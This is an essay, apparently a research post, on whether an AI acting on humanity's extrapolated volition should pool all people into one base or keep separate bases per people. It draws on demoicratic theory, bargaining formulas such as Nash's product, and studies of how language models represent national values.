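But in Arbital's check, the AI does something no treaty could: it removes from the contributors' reasoning any thought of what they might gain by refusing, so that they judge only whether the result is too bad to allow. A government with this kind of veto could refuse a risk it feared, as Belgium did over the Russian assets, but could not hold out for a concession on something else. The drawback is that a people would give up its main bargaining tool, relying on the assurances of whoever built the AI.

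Only separate bases can amount to a demoicracy, in which peoples govern together but not as one. Pooling everyone into one base means treating humanity as a single demos, though a cautious one. Giving each people its own AI is closer to a treaty among sovereign states, because a people that declines a deal isn't bound by it. If the base is pooled but each people has a veto, the peoples can refuse the result but have no part in shaping it. That arrangement satisfies Cheneval and Schimmelfennig's principle that each people controls the basic rules it lives under, but not their principle that citizens and peoples have an equal part in making the common laws.

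An AI with a separate base for each people would still need several additions to qualify as a demoicracy. Its joint decisions would have to count persons as well as peoples. The living members of each people, and not just the AI's estimate of their wiser selves, would have to authorise the arrangement. Each people would also have to be able to withdraw its base, after which the AI would stop acting on that people's affairs. If the remaining peoples had a superhuman planner and the departing people had none, this right might be of as little use as Greece's right to leave the EU was in 2015.

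### Why Yudkowsky wanted a single base

Yudkowsky's case for one base begins with the claim that the programmers are ordinary people who deserve no larger say than anyone else, so they should refer the choice of values back to humanity. In his example, members of al-Qaeda are building such an AI and are careful enough to worry that they may be mistaken. They ask what advice they would give an atheist American Jew who was building one instead. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless. The best advice he might accept is to use the whole world as the extrapolation base, and by the same reasoning they should take that advice themselves.

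Yudkowsky turns this into a rule by proposing to delete each adviser's own name from any advice before he reads it. Dennis then gains nothing by advising "give the world to Dennis", while "include everyone" is unchanged. He hoped that groups who accepted the rule would have nothing to fight over. But the rule does not settle whether to use one base or several. A Dane can recommend a separate base for every people without mentioning Denmark, and a German can recommend a pool without mentioning Germany, though each knows which option favours their own country.

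In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave another reason why a pool might prevent conflict. He imagined a member of the Taliban and a Swedish humanist, who would both be unhappy with a compromise such as letting girls attend school for only part of their childhood. Both might still accept a single base that included all humanity, because each believes his own values are correct and expects that people would adopt them if they were better informed and less prejudiced. Bostrom also denied that a pool would blend the world's cultures into one, since the AI would act only where people's wishes agreed.

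Arbital adds that "everyone alive" is an obvious choice of whom to include, so people can settle on it without long negotiations. It compares the base to a scientific method. Two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron would both reject an average of their figures, but they could agree to let an AI work out the answer from the evidence, partly because neither of them knows the answer yet.

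Yudkowsky's remaining argument is that mistakes would be permanent if an AI started by giving every individual a separate volition. The programmers would have to decide how those volitions interact, and nobody could correct their mistakes later, because no collective decision would have authority over the individuals. A collective process could still hand power to individuals if people turned out to want that, a move he calls a "one-way hatch".

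This argument applies less strictly to peoples, because moving power back from the parts to the whole is hard for them but not impossible. The EU's vetoes show the difficulty. But peoples have sometimes merged by agreement, as East and West Germany did in 1990, and separate bases could include a rule for changing the design, such as Schütze's qualified majority.

Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, objected that the argument about avoiding a fight discounts the politics that come before any such AI exists. The groups with the most to gain from ignoring Yudkowsky's rule may be the ones most able to build the AI. Arbital's later check is a partial concession on this point, since it gives the AI's builders a say that a farmer in Malawi does not have.

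### Would separate bases restart the fight?

The Taliban and the humanist can share a pool because both think their values are right for everyone. But peoples also want to protect many things that they don't think everyone should adopt. An Estonian may want her grandchildren to speak Estonian because it is her people's language, without expecting humanity to take it up after enough thought. Estonians would make up less than 0.02 per cent of a pool of eight billion, so the language's protection would depend on what outsiders wanted. The pool might well protect it, since few outsiders strongly want it to die, but a base of their own would give Estonians a firmer guarantee and less reason to oppose the project.

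Moral uncertainty gives some support to using several extrapolation bases. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) point out that people are unsure both what is right and whether the answer is the same for everybody or relative to a frame of reference. If there is one answer, and reflection tends to find it, the Taliban and the humanist have a reason to wait for the result of extrapolating everyone together. If answers are relative, at least one of them will wait in vain. Yudkowsky's AI would then not intervene in their dispute, which would leave girls in school in Sweden but would not help girls in Kandahar.

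Separate bases would also create disputes that a pool avoids. Yudkowsky could say that his process would not mention who gets Alsace-Lorraine, but separate bases would require assigning the Alsatians to one of them. Boundaries would matter more if small peoples had extra weight. With one vote per people, the people of 60 million could reorganise itself as six peoples of 10 million and hold six votes out of nine instead of one out of four. With square-root weights, splitting this way would raise its share from 43 to 65 per cent. A government might also expel a minority before the AI recorded who belonged to which people. A pool would not reward splitting, though it would reward having more children.

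The governments most able to start a fight would be those that expected to build the strongest AI by themselves. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's population and China about 17 per cent, so in a pool they would already give up most of the influence they might hope for. If 200 peoples had one vote each, either country would have 0.5 per cent. Separate bases with equal weight would therefore reassure the Estonians by taking even more influence from the Americans and the Chinese. A great power that mainly wanted to be left alone might still accept separate bases, since it would keep control of its own affairs. One that wanted to shape the rest of the world would prefer the pool or no agreement.

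Separate bases would ease each people's fear of being outvoted on its own affairs, but they would also revive disputes over where to draw the boundaries between peoples and how much weight to give each one. They are more likely than a single base to keep the peace if the peoples agree on the list of members and the rule for changing it before anyone knows what the AI will recommend, and if they decide only a few matters jointly.

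### Reflecting apart or together

Nicolaïdis describes how peoples in a demoicracy open up to one another as "sharing, pooling, enmeshing, but not unifying". By pooling she means using some powers jointly, which does not require combining their extrapolation bases. She calls this openness "asymptotic", like a curve that keeps approaching a line without reaching it. To apply her description, an AI would have to decide whether the peoples reflect before or after they meet.

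Yudkowsky thought it a mistake to extrapolate a person as if she made all her decisions alone in a padded cell. Dealing with others is part of what makes people kinder, so a model that left this out would be less accurate and less likely to reflect the best in them. The same problem can arise when a whole people is extrapolated in isolation. Two peoples that once fought a war may each have textbooks that blame the other. An AI could correct the facts in both, but with nobody from the other side to answer back, each people would find it harder to decide whether its remaining grievance was worth keeping, and might end up with the same prejudices and better arguments for them.

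Reflecting together has the opposite danger. Suppose that two peoples hold positions *x* and *y* on a scale from 0 to 1, and that in each round of discussion each moves a fraction *c* of the way towards the other. The gap between them then changes as follows:

new gap = (1 − 2*c*) × old gap

If *c* is 0.05, the gap shrinks by a tenth in every round. A gap of 0.6 falls to about 0.21 after ten rounds and to 0.003 after fifty. Less contact slows this down, but any steady influence in both directions eventually makes the two positions the same. The statistician Morris DeGroot showed this for a general version of the model in 1974.

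Small peoples move further than large ones. If everyone listens equally to everyone else, their positions converge on the average across all individuals. If 60 million people start at 0.8 and 5 million at 0.2, the average is about 0.75. The larger people moves by about 0.05 and the smaller by about 0.55, twelve times as far, even though every individual had equal influence.

The sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen studied a different version, in which people also stay attached to where they started. If each people gives a weight *a* to its original position in every round, the gap settles at

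*a* / (1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − 2*c*)) × original gap

With *a* at 0.1 and *c* at 0.05, a little over half of the original difference remains, however long the discussion goes on. This is much closer to what Nicolaïdis describes. It suggests that peoples can talk indefinitely without becoming one, provided that something keeps drawing each of them back to its own starting point. Real argument differs from averaging, because one good objection can change a mind after many repetitions have failed to, and contact sometimes drives people further apart.

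Choosing the anchor is difficult because the formula treats attachment to a language the same as attachment to a prejudice. Yudkowsky would let people's own wishes decide which of their desires to carry forward, so Estonians might choose to keep their language and drop their resentment of a neighbour. But if a people chooses before it has met any others, it may keep any prejudice it has, and if it chooses afterwards, its larger neighbours will already have influenced the choice.

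A workable compromise is for the peoples to share their reasons before each reaches its own verdict. The AI would give every people the same facts and let each hear the others' objections, including complaints about that people's treatment of them. Each people would then settle its view internally. This fits Nicolaïdis's demand that citizens be able to defend their decisions from a standpoint their neighbours might share, and it keeps a large people from winning just because it has more members. A people should still be free to change its mind when its neighbours have the better argument, and this arrangement would allow that.

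### If the peoples come to agree

Past experience gives little reason to expect that reflection would lead all the peoples to the same conclusion on most subjects. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) cites research which found that the values people report in surveys have been diverging between countries over the past four decades. This is only weak evidence about extrapolated volition, because surveys record the values people hold in ordinary life rather than those they would reach through careful reflection, but societies have not simply become alike as they have grown richer and better informed.

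If the peoples converge on a policy, the AI can carry it out without merging the bases, because each people has endorsed it. Such agreement is stronger evidence for the policy if the peoples reached it separately, because four separate conclusions are something like four independent opinions. If they reflected together, one persuasive people may have convinced the other three.

They might also converge on wanting to be a single people. The AI should be much slower to act on this. Yudkowsky wanted his process to keep options open where humanity's course depended on decisions it had not yet made, and to require much more agreement to steer people into one particular future than to prevent a disaster. A merger would be hard to undo, and a prediction that Danes and Germans would eventually want one does not mean they have agreed to it. The AI could tell them what it expects and keep the bases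 apart until they decide. If they never decide but stop thinking of themselves as different, the separate bases will gradually come to protect only the extra weight of whoever lives in the smaller territory, and the joint rule should allow for that.

Apparent agreement can also come from a faulty model. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) compared language models' descriptions of national cultures with survey data. The models placed all the countries close together, near the middle of almost every scale, while the survey results were more spread out. An AI that described every people as moderate would find much common ground that didn't exist.

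### Peoples without a democracy

Cheneval and Schimmelfennig limited their theory to liberal democratic peoples. An AI with the same limit would exclude much of the world, including people disqualified by governments they never chose. A pooled base avoids this problem because it includes a North Korean and a Norwegian on the same terms.

Separate bases can come close to this if the AI extrapolates the volition of a people's members and ignores its institutions. An AI could then improve on the EU, where Viktor Orbán's veto counted as Hungary's regardless of what Hungarians thought. The worst flaw of reading a people's volition from its institutions is that it would let a dictator speak for a whole people.

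The AI would still have less information to work from in such countries. Daryani and colleagues found that missing answers in the World Values Survey, a long-running survey of many countries, were concentrated on sensitive questions in authoritarian, religious and post-conflict societies. People may also give the answer that seems safe. An extrapolation could correct for censorship by imagining that people knew more, but this would move it further from anything they have actually said, and Yudkowsky's own warning about distance would apply.

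Even after reflection, some peoples might still want to deny other peoples or their own minorities a voice. Expelling them would also punish their members who disagreed, much as expelling a state from the EU would. Arbital's fallback suggests a narrower remedy, in which the AI would leave out the parts of anyone's volition that would disregard other people's wishes and welfare if given the power, and keep the rest. A believer could still contribute a wish to live by religious law, but not a wish to impose it on people who reject it. The filter would apply equally to democratic peoples, several of which ran colonial empires while holding free elections at home. But it is still a liberal rule, and a people that rejects it could fairly object that the AI had settled the most important question before consulting anyone.

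Dissenters have the strongest reason to prefer a single pooled base. It would count an Iranian woman who wants to go unveiled together with women elsewhere who think she should be able to. With separate bases, a joint rule that counts persons as well as peoples would restore her weight on shared matters, but not on matters her people treats as its own.

### What models know about national values

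Every design except the pooled base needs to represent each people separately. Researchers have tested how well language models can do this, mostly by comparing their answers with surveys. In 2023 a team at Anthropic published GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions from the World Values Survey and Pew Research Center polls. They compared the probability a model gave each answer with the share of people in each country who chose it. By default, the model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries.

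In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) then questioned how much such tests reveal. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 of these questions that people in 15 countries had also answered. Irrelevant changes in format, such as listing the options in reverse order or asking for a number instead of words, often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries. That standard deviation was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, or only about a third of a step on a four-point scale.

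They also told the models to answer as people from a particular country would. On average, the models' answers were then 6.14 times as far from people's answers as the answers of people in different countries were from one another. An automatic method for improving the prompt reduced this to 1.94 times. On average, asking people in some other country would have been a better way to learn what Jordanians thought than asking a model to answer as a Jordanian.

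The form of a question can make a model look biased between peoples. GPT-4o favoured some nationalities when Khan and colleagues made it choose between saving lives in different countries, but it chose a neutral option every time they offered one.

Collecting preferences directly has a different weakness. Developers usually learn what people want by having a model write several answers and asking people to pick one. If someone who is grieving would like a religious reply and every answer is secular, her choice will not show it. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this problem with 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Zhang and colleagues hand-picked model-generated answers to everyday requests so that people could choose between traditional and secular values, or between an emphasis on security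 and one on self-expression. People's choices varied widely in all five countries. When 21 models answered the same requests in English, nearly all the answers leaned towards secular and self-expressive values, which matched only 41 per cent of people's preferences.

Asking one model to write four answers that reflected diverse values raised the share of sets with at least one traditional answer from 15 to 60 per cent. This worked better than collecting answers from all 21 models. The team used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries. The dataset would be useful for either kind of base, but it also shows how much a single "French" or "Indian" set of values would leave out.

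Newer models estimate a country's present values better than they estimate how those values have changed. Daryani and colleagues tested four recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on ten survey questions for 40 countries, with results going back to about 1999. They asked each model what share of a country's population would choose each answer, and averaged ten responses to each question. They then plotted the models' estimates and the survey results on the same two-dimensional map of values.

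The models generally put countries near their latest surveyed positions, though several years behind. They did worse when the researchers named a particular year and traced each country's path across the map. They captured only part of the actual change, added movement where there had been little, and rarely reproduced a country's change of direction. This matters more for extrapolation than a small error about the present would, because extrapolation predicts how values would change. A model that misses reversals may predict that a people's values will keep moving in the same direction.

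Most of these tests also treat a state as a people. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026), for example, uses 101 survey questions and thirteen combinations of country and language. One combination pairs Canada with French, which comes close to treating French-speaking Canadians as a separate group. But Spanish appears only with Argentina, Colombia and Mexico. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) examines what besides nationality shapes how well models match Europeans' values.

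All this research measures surveyed views, not reflective ones. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) explains that other evidence, such as natural speech or everyday decisions, does not yet cover enough countries in a comparable form. But a model could match every survey and still fail to predict what the respondents would think after a year of study and argument. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) warns against mistaking a high representativeness score for real alignment, even with people's present values.

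Extrapolation can be partly tested. Researchers could ask a model to predict how a random sample of Danes would change their minds after several days of briefings and discussion, then hold the event and compare the results. Running it once with Danes alone and once with Danes and Germans together would also give some evidence on how much it matters whether peoples reflect before or after they meet. No such event could test extrapolation as far as Yudkowsky had in mind, but a model that predicted the results badly would deserve little trust in predicting changes over thirty years.

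### One document or many national models

Leading developers do not use any of the four designs. OpenAI has one Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, for users everywhere. Anthropic similarly publishes a constitution for Claude. Users can adjust a model's behaviour with instructions, so a Dane and a Brazilian may get quite different answers, but the companies set the limits for both.

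Steingrüber and Baum separate choosing an AI's norms from making the AI follow them. Written constitutions and training on human feedback do the latter, and they work the same way whether experts or the public supply the content. Several peoples, rather than a company, could therefore write a single document together, and each could approve it through its own parliament. Steingrüber and Baum suggest that giving everyone affected a say might justify an AI's norms when nobody can prove them correct. They leave open how the affected should divide into peoples, a question demoicratic theory would add.

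Some countries are building their own models. Switzerland's Apertus, which two public universities and the national supercomputing centre released in 2025, is a step towards one AI per people. Its many languages include Swiss German and Romansh, and its developers trained it partly on a charter of values drawn from Swiss political life, such as neutrality and consensus. The researchers wrote the charter themselves, so the Swiss people did not decide on it as they would on a constitutional amendment.

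*LKValues* (2026) describes work on aligning language models with the values of Sri Lankan society. Sri Lanka's government fought a civil war against Tamil separatists until 2009, so a single set of Sri Lankan values raises much the same question as a pooled base for the whole world.

National models could lead to one AI per people without anyone choosing that design, because a government needs nobody else's consent to train a model. These AIs would not be equally powerful. Bostrom warned that an AI might be able to commit itself irrevocably to a position and prove to other AIs that it had done so. The first AI to do this could refuse any deal that gave it less than nearly all of the gains. If the strongest AI belonged to someone else, the Estonians could have to accept whatever deal they were offered, even if their own AI understood them perfectly.

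## Combining the bases on shared matters

If each people had its own AI, the strongest AI could dictate the terms of any deal. A single AI with separate bases could instead follow a rule that the peoples accepted beforehand. Double majorities and Penrose's square-root weights are rules of this kind, but they count only a yes or no from each side. An AI that could extrapolate a people's volition could also estimate how much each outcome would matter to that people. Economists have several formulas for combining such estimates, and these can lead to different decisions.

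### One river and three rules

Suppose three peoples share a river and must choose one of three plans for its water. They make up 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the union's population. The AI has estimated how much each people would value each plan after reflection, where 0 is the value to that people of the outcome if the three reach no agreement.

| Plan | Largest people (60%) | Middle people (30%) | Smallest people (10%) | Weighted sum | Product of gains | Lowest value |
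|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 1 | 1 | **6.4** | 10 | 1 |
| Y | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4.8 | **75** | 3 |
| Z | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 64 | **4** |

Let *u* be the value of a plan to a people, *w* that people's share of the population, and *d* its disagreement point, meaning what it gets without a joint decision. The AI could choose the plan with:

- the highest weighted sum, Σ *wu*
- the highest Nash product, Π (*u* − *d*), which multiplies the peoples' gains over their disagreement points
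- the highest minimum *u*, which is the best outcome for the worst-off people

The weighted sum selects X, the Nash product selects Y and the worst-off rule selects Z, although the peoples' values are the same throughout. This form of the Nash product gives every people equal weight. To give larger peoples more weight, the AI can raise each people's gain to the power of its population share before multiplying. Y still scores highest, at about 4.75, compared with 4 for Z and just under 4 for X.

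### The assumptions behind the formulas

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi derived the weighted sum from three assumptions. The first two are that each party, and whoever decides for the group, has consistent preferences about risky prospects, of the kind that maximising an expected value would produce. The third is that if every party is indifferent between two prospects, the group's decision-maker is too. The decision-maker must then be maximising a weighted sum of the parties' utilities, the numbers that represent how much they value each outcome. The proof doesn't determine the weights, so using population shares is a further choice in favour of the equality of persons.

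The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to Harsanyi's assumption about the group's decision-maker. If two peoples with equal claims both need a reservoir and the union can build only one, tossing a coin seems fairer than giving the reservoir to one of them outright. With equal weights and equal needs, the weighted sum is the same either way. A decision-maker who prefers the coin toss therefore violates Harsanyi's assumptions, but it is hard to see that preference as a mistake.

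John Nash derived the product in 1950 from four conditions:

1. No available agreement would make one party better off without making another worse off.
2. Parties in identical positions get the same.
3. Changing the units or the zero point of one party's scale doesn't change the agreement.
4. If the parties would choose an agreement from a long list, they would also choose it from a shorter list that still contains it.

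Only the product satisfies all four conditions. Raising gains to the power of population shares gives up the condition about identical positions. The condition about shorter lists has attracted the most criticism. In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a different solution, in which a party's claim depends partly on the best outcome it could have hoped for. Under their solution, removing X from the river plans could weaken the largest people's claim, because X was its best option, even though X was not going to win.

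The worst-off rule rests on a strong view of equality, which the economist Peter Hammond stated as an axiom in 1976. Under this axiom, a change that helps a worse-off party and hurts a better-off one is an improvement, however small the help and however large the harm, as long as the better-off party remains better off. In the move from Y to Z, 90 per cent of the union's population lose one unit each and the other 10 per cent gain one. The rule would still favour Z if Y were worth 1,000 to each of the two larger peoples.

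Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026), in *The Structure of Bridging*, show how closely the three rules are related. They study statements that win support from groups which usually disagree, and one of their measures is a weighted average with an adjustable parameter *p*:

*M* = (Σ *w* *u*ᵖ)^(1/*p*)

When *p* is 1, this is the weighted sum. As *p* approaches 0 it becomes the population-weighted product, and as *p* falls towards minus infinity it becomes the lowest value. Blair and colleagues define the measure for two groups, but the formula works for more. In the river example, X wins if *p* is above about 0.3, Z wins if it is below about −7, and Y wins in between. The peoples could therefore bargain over a single number that sets how much priority the worse-off get, rather than arguing about three principles.

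### Whose units?

Before the AI can add up the peoples' values or find the lowest, it has to measure them all on one scale. A people's own preferences don't determine that scale. They show that the smallest people ranks Z above Y and how much risk it would accept to get Z, but not whether a unit of value to that people equals a unit to its neighbours.

If the AI had measured the smallest people's values in units a tenth the size, X, Y and Z would have been worth 10, 30 and 40 to that people. The weighted sums would become 7.3, 7.5 and 7.6, so Z would win instead of X. The options' lowest values would become 1, 5 and 4, so Y would win instead of Z. All three products would be ten times larger, so Y would still win under Nash's rule.

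Setting every people's best plan at 1 and its worst at 0 gives a people choosing between two colours of paint on a bridge the same range as one that might lose its drinking water, so the method is less neutral than it looks. The result also depends on which plans are listed. Adding a plan that every people finds terrible shrinks the differences in score among the others.

The Nash product avoids the problem by making no comparisons between peoples. If every plan mattered ten times as much to the smallest people, the product would still select the same plan. This is a serious drawback for anyone who agrees with Bellamy that equal votes are unfair when stakes are very unequal. An AI that understood minds well might be able to compare how much two individuals would suffer from a water shortage. Comparing two peoples also requires deciding whether losing a language harms a people beyond the harm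 to each of its speakers, the question that divides demoicratic theorists from individualists.

### What happens without an agreement

Now suppose that each people could get 2 by managing its own stretch of the river. X would leave the middle and smallest peoples with 1 each, so both would veto it. The AI has to exclude X before it multiplies the gains, because X's gains of 8, −1 and −1 have a positive product, 8, despite the two losses. Y has a higher product than Z, 9 compared with 8, and a higher weighted sum, so both of those rules now lead to Y, while the worst-off rule still leads to Z.

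Nash also allowed the parties to agree on a lottery between plans. With disagreement points of 0, no lottery would beat Y. With disagreement points of 2, the best agreement would give Y a two-thirds chance and Z a one-third chance, raising the product of expected gains to about 9.5.

A people can therefore benefit from having a better alternative to the agreement. If the smallest people could get 2.5 on its own and the AI had to choose a plan outright, the product would fall to 4.5 for Y and to 6 for Z. The smallest people would then get Z, which it prefers, without having to use its alternative.

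A people can also benefit from making the others' alternatives worse. Suppose the largest people could build a dam upstream that was worth 4.7 to it and left the other two with nothing. It would veto Z, which would be worth less to it than the dam. The Nash product would be 0.3 × 5 × 3, or 4.5, for Y and 5.3 × 1 × 1, or 5.3, for X, so the formula would now lead to X. It divides the gains from cooperation fairly only if the peoples' alternatives to cooperating are fair.

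Someone therefore has to decide how to set each people's disagreement point. Using the existing situation is simple, but it favours any people that has already built a dam. Using whatever each people could achieve alone would let threats determine the result, much as the closed banks weakened Greece in 2015. Nicolaïdis demands that procedures offset such differences in power, which suggests calculating it as if all the peoples managed their own affairs without deliberately harming one another. The peoples would still have to agree on what counts as harm, and no people can manage some matters, such as the climate, on its own.

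The whole arrangement also has a disagreement point. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two nations deciding whether to deploy one extremely powerful AI together. If sharing it is unattractive or the bargaining is too complicated, they may race to build separate systems, which leaves less time to make either system safe. Critch points out that efficiency alone cannot produce a deal. An AI that served only one nation would be efficient, since no change could help the other nation without making the first worse off, but the other nation would never agree to it.

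### When the peoples expect different things

In the river example, everyone accepts the same forecast of what each plan would do. Critch shows that fixed weights can become inefficient when the parties hold different beliefs.

Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values the whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the robot will see a red cake, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will see a green one. Neither cares about the colour. If the robot splits the cake in half, each gets 20. But if it gives Alice the whole cake when it sees red and Bob the whole cake when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30, or 27. Both prefer this arrangement, which amounts to a bet on the colour.

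No fixed weights can reproduce the bet. If Alice's utility has weight *r* and Bob's has 1 − *r*, giving Alice the whole cake scores 30*r*, giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − *r*), and splitting it scores 20. The robot gives Alice the whole cake only if *r* is at least two thirds, and gives it to Bob only if *r* is at most one third. No value of *r* meets both conditions, so the robot has to change the weights depending on whether it sees red or green.

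Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, derive the general rule. An efficient machine uses each party's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that party. After every observation, it also updates the parties' weights:

new weight ∝ old weight × the probability that the party gave to what happened

If the parties share all their beliefs, these probabilities are equal and the weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem. Suppose instead that two peoples start with equal weights, but one puts the probability of a drought next year at 0.8 and the other at 0.2. If the drought comes, the weights become 0.5 × 0.8 to 0.5 × 0.2, or 80:20. If a second event occurs to which each gave the same probability as before, the weights become about 94:6. After ten such events, the people with the worse forecasts has less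 than a millionth of the total weight.

Both peoples can accept this in advance because each expects to end up with most of the weight. The people that expects a drought thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of getting 80 per cent of the weight and a 20 per cent chance of getting 20 per cent, an average of 68 per cent. The other people makes the same calculation about its own weight.

Desai and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated agent crossing a frozen lake, laid out as a grid. One party wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed its moves always worked. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed one move in five slipped. When every move worked, the agent first headed for goal 2, but after eight successes it turned towards goal 1. Each success multiplied the ratio of the first party's weight to the second's by 1/0.8, so eight successes multiplied it by about six.

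The agent was then put on a lake where moves could slip, and its first move slipped. The party that had thought slipping impossible immediately lost all its weight. It could never regain any, because the rule multiplies by the old weight, which was now zero. This is a harsh result for a people whose religion or ideology makes it certain of something that turns out to be false.

### Can a fading base survive?

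A people whose weight has fallen to 6 per cent still have a separate base in the sense that the AI keeps their values apart and can calculate what they want. But they have almost no part in joint decisions. Demoicracy requires the peoples to govern together, so a base that the AI preserves but hardly ever acts on is like the Danes' seats in the imagined Bundestag.

The rule also gives a people more power over values because it predicted facts better. A people may be poor at forecasting droughts and still have good reasons for wanting to keep the river wild. Critch admits that the result is counterintuitive but argues that if the parties reject it, they give up a deal that both prefer.

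In 2004, Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler gave a reason to doubt that such agreement should be decisive. Two men may both want to fight a duel because each is sure he will win. They agree to the duel only because they disagree about who will win, and at least one of them is badly wrong. The cake bet has the same weakness. Whatever the colour, one person gets 30 and the other gets nothing, whereas splitting the cake gives them 40 in total. If their utilities can be added, the bet is worse in total under any single estimate of the chance of red.

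The peoples could agree on a fixed floor below which no weight may fall. In the cake example, the weights move to 90:10 after either colour. A floor of 30 per cent would change them to 70:30, but the robot would still give the whole cake to the winner, so the bet would remain. A floor of 40 per cent would make the robot split the cake every time, and each person's expected value would drop from 27 to 20. This drop is the loss of efficiency, but it is measured by forecasts that cannot both be right. The argument about the duel suggests that the loss is worth accepting.

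The right to leave also limits how far the weights can move. Desai and colleagues simulated how the losing party would rate its prospects as the agent travelled, and found that this rating collapsed once the agent turned away from that party's goal. They warn that such a party may be tempted to end the cooperation. If the losing party is free to leave, the other party will expect it to do so and will not stake much on the bet. A fixed floor matters most for a people that would be badly harmed by leaving.

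Extrapolation should make these bets rarer. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) assumes that the parties know one another's beliefs and still don't want to change their own. Peoples with the same evidence and time to think would probably disagree about fewer facts. The remaining disagreements might concern prophecies or forecasts that no present evidence could settle. The AI could inform the peoples before setting the weights, so that no people would lose influence because of an error it would have corrected.

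### Methods that people have tried

Several working systems combine the views of different groups. They use votes, rankings or comparisons from present-day people, so they test the formulas for combining views but not extrapolation.

Polis is an online platform on which people write short comments and vote on one another's. It has informed Taiwan's policy on ride-sharing. The software sorts participants into groups that vote alike, then estimates how likely a random member of each group is to agree with a comment. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* describes the calculation. Each group's estimate is the number who agree plus 1, divided by the number who voted plus 2. The software then multiplies the groups' estimates together. This resembles a Nash product with agreement rates in place of gains.

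This protects small groups. Suppose that groups of 600 and 300 people all agree with a comment and a group of eight all disagree. The small group's estimate is 1/10, so the comment scores about 0.10 even though 99 per cent of people support it. A comment that 75 per cent of each group supports scores about 0.39.

Remesh, a platform the United Nations has used in peace efforts in Libya, usually starts with groups the organisers have named and ranks responses by the worst-off rule. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) describes this as treating population groups as individuals and taking the lowest level of agreement among them. In 2024 Andrew Konya and colleagues used similar methods with about 140 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. They reported in 2025 that at least 84 per cent of participants on each side supported the resulting joint statements.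 The groups were much like separate bases, but peacebuilders are unusually willing to seek agreement, so the result is weak evidence about Israelis and Palestinians in general.

Blair and colleagues found that Remesh and Polis give their highest scores to different splits of support between groups. Suppose there is one group of 70 people and another of 30, and 60 of the 100 approve a statement. Remesh's measure is highest when 42 of the 60 come from the larger group and 18 from the smaller, so that 60% of each group approves. Polis's is highest when 30 come from each group, which is everyone in the smaller group but fewer than half of the larger one.

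Blair and colleagues also tested Polis's measure on votes from an experiment during the 2007 French presidential election, in which 2,836 people could approve as many of the 12 candidates as they liked. The centrist François Bayrou won approval from 47 per cent, drawn from across the political range, yet Polis's measure ranked him eleventh because of how the software happened to group the voters. When they hid more than half of the votes, to imitate a platform on which people see only some of the comments, the ranking became noticeably less reliable. A typical Polis dataset contains only about 15 per cent of the possible votes.

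Their alternative divides the participants many times instead of once, separating those who approve each comment from those who don't. The new measures score a statement by how well it does on both sides of each division, averaged across all the divisions. They ranked Bayrou first, and their rankings stayed stable when votes were missing. This could help a union whose real disagreements are between generations or classes rather than between peoples. But a demoicrat would object that it replaces the peoples with shifting clusters of opinion, when a people is also supposed to have institutions and a shared public life.

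The Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers named after the philosopher, writes statements that a group might share. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 participants, who preferred its statements to those of human mediators and often moved closer together. It works in several steps:

1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
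2. A language model drafts a number of group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings in a simulated election and shows the group the winning drafts.
5. The members rank these and criticise the winner, and the system uses their criticisms to write a new set.

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, an essay on the system, reports that the simulated election did the most to make the statements popular. The earlier version had combined estimates of how strongly each person agreed, using formulas that ranged from weighting everyone equally to the worst-off rule. Rankings avoid comparing the strength of different people's preferences and leave less room for exaggeration. In the river example, if the AI counts each people's ranking once, Y beats both X and Z by two peoples to one. If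 it counts persons, X wins because the largest people makes up a majority of the population.

The essay also reports that the first statements reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to how many people held them, but that the minority had more than its share of influence after the round of criticism. This extra influence may be desirable in a demoicracy, though nobody designed the system to produce it. The groups had at most five members, all in the United Kingdom, so the experiment did not test agreement between peoples.

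To include more people, the essay suggests dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then repeating the process among groups of tables. This looks much like having separate bases, and participants could inspect the statement at every level. But dissenting views could be dropped from one level to the next. If each of the three levels decided by six votes to four, as few as 216 of the 1,000 residents could determine the result. The Habermas Machine looks for wide agreement rather than a bare majority, which should reduce this risk.

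### Training one model for several groups

Researchers have also applied the worst-off rule to the training of language models. Developers usually train a "reward model" to predict which of two answers people prefer, and then train the language model to score well on it. A single reward model averages everyone's preferences. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a language model trained this way fits a group worse the more distinctive its preferences are and the smaller its share of the data.

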